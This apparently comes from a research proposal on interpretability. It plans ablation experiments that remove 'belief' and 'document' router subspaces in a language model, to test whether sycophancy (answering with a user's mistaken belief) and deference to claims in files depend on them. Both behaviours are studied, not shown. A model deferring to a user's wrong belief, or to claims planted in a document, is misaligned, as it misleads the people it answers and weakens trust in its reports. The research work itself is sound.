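| Without the belief router, the model follows the user less and the file as often as before. Without the document router, the reverse happens. | Deference to users and to files depends on separate routers. |
| Removing either router makes the model follow both sources less. | The two kinds of deference share a pathway. |
| The model follows the sources less only when both routers are missing. | Either router can do the work of the other. |
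| The model can't report the claims but still follows them as often. | Deference does not depend on these routers. |
| The model can report the claims but follows them less. | The removed subspaces affect acceptance as well as reports, or the removal caused more general damage. |
| Neither the reports nor deference change. | The removal did not work in these prompts, so the test is uninformative. |

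The model's reports of what the user believes are essential because the routers come from short texts about cups and may not work in a long multiple-choice prompt. If the model could still report the user's belief after the belief router was removed, unchanged sycophancy would be no evidence about the router's role.

Deference may well persist even when removing the belief router makes the reports fail. The router selects a character's colour when the question is about the character's belief, but "Which answer is correct?" is about reality. The router may be inactive for that question, in which case removing it would change little.

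Sycophancy could also be a routing error, in which the model answers a question about reality partly from the user's frame. The researchers could first compare the activations at the last token when the model follows the user and when it doesn't. If sycophancy is such an error, the part of the activations inside the belief router should look more like it does in questions about beliefs when the model follows the user. Removing the *reality* router should also make the model follow the user more often, as it made OLMo-2 answer questions about the real cup with Anna's colour.

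A prompt in which the user and a file disagree would help to interpret a fall in sycophancy. Suppose the right answer is A, the user believes B and the file gives C, with the options and the order of the two claims varied as in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. If the model moves from B to C without the belief router, it has stopped following the user but still follows the file. If it moves from B to A, it has become less likely to accept either claim. A test with only the user's claim could not distinguish these two effects.
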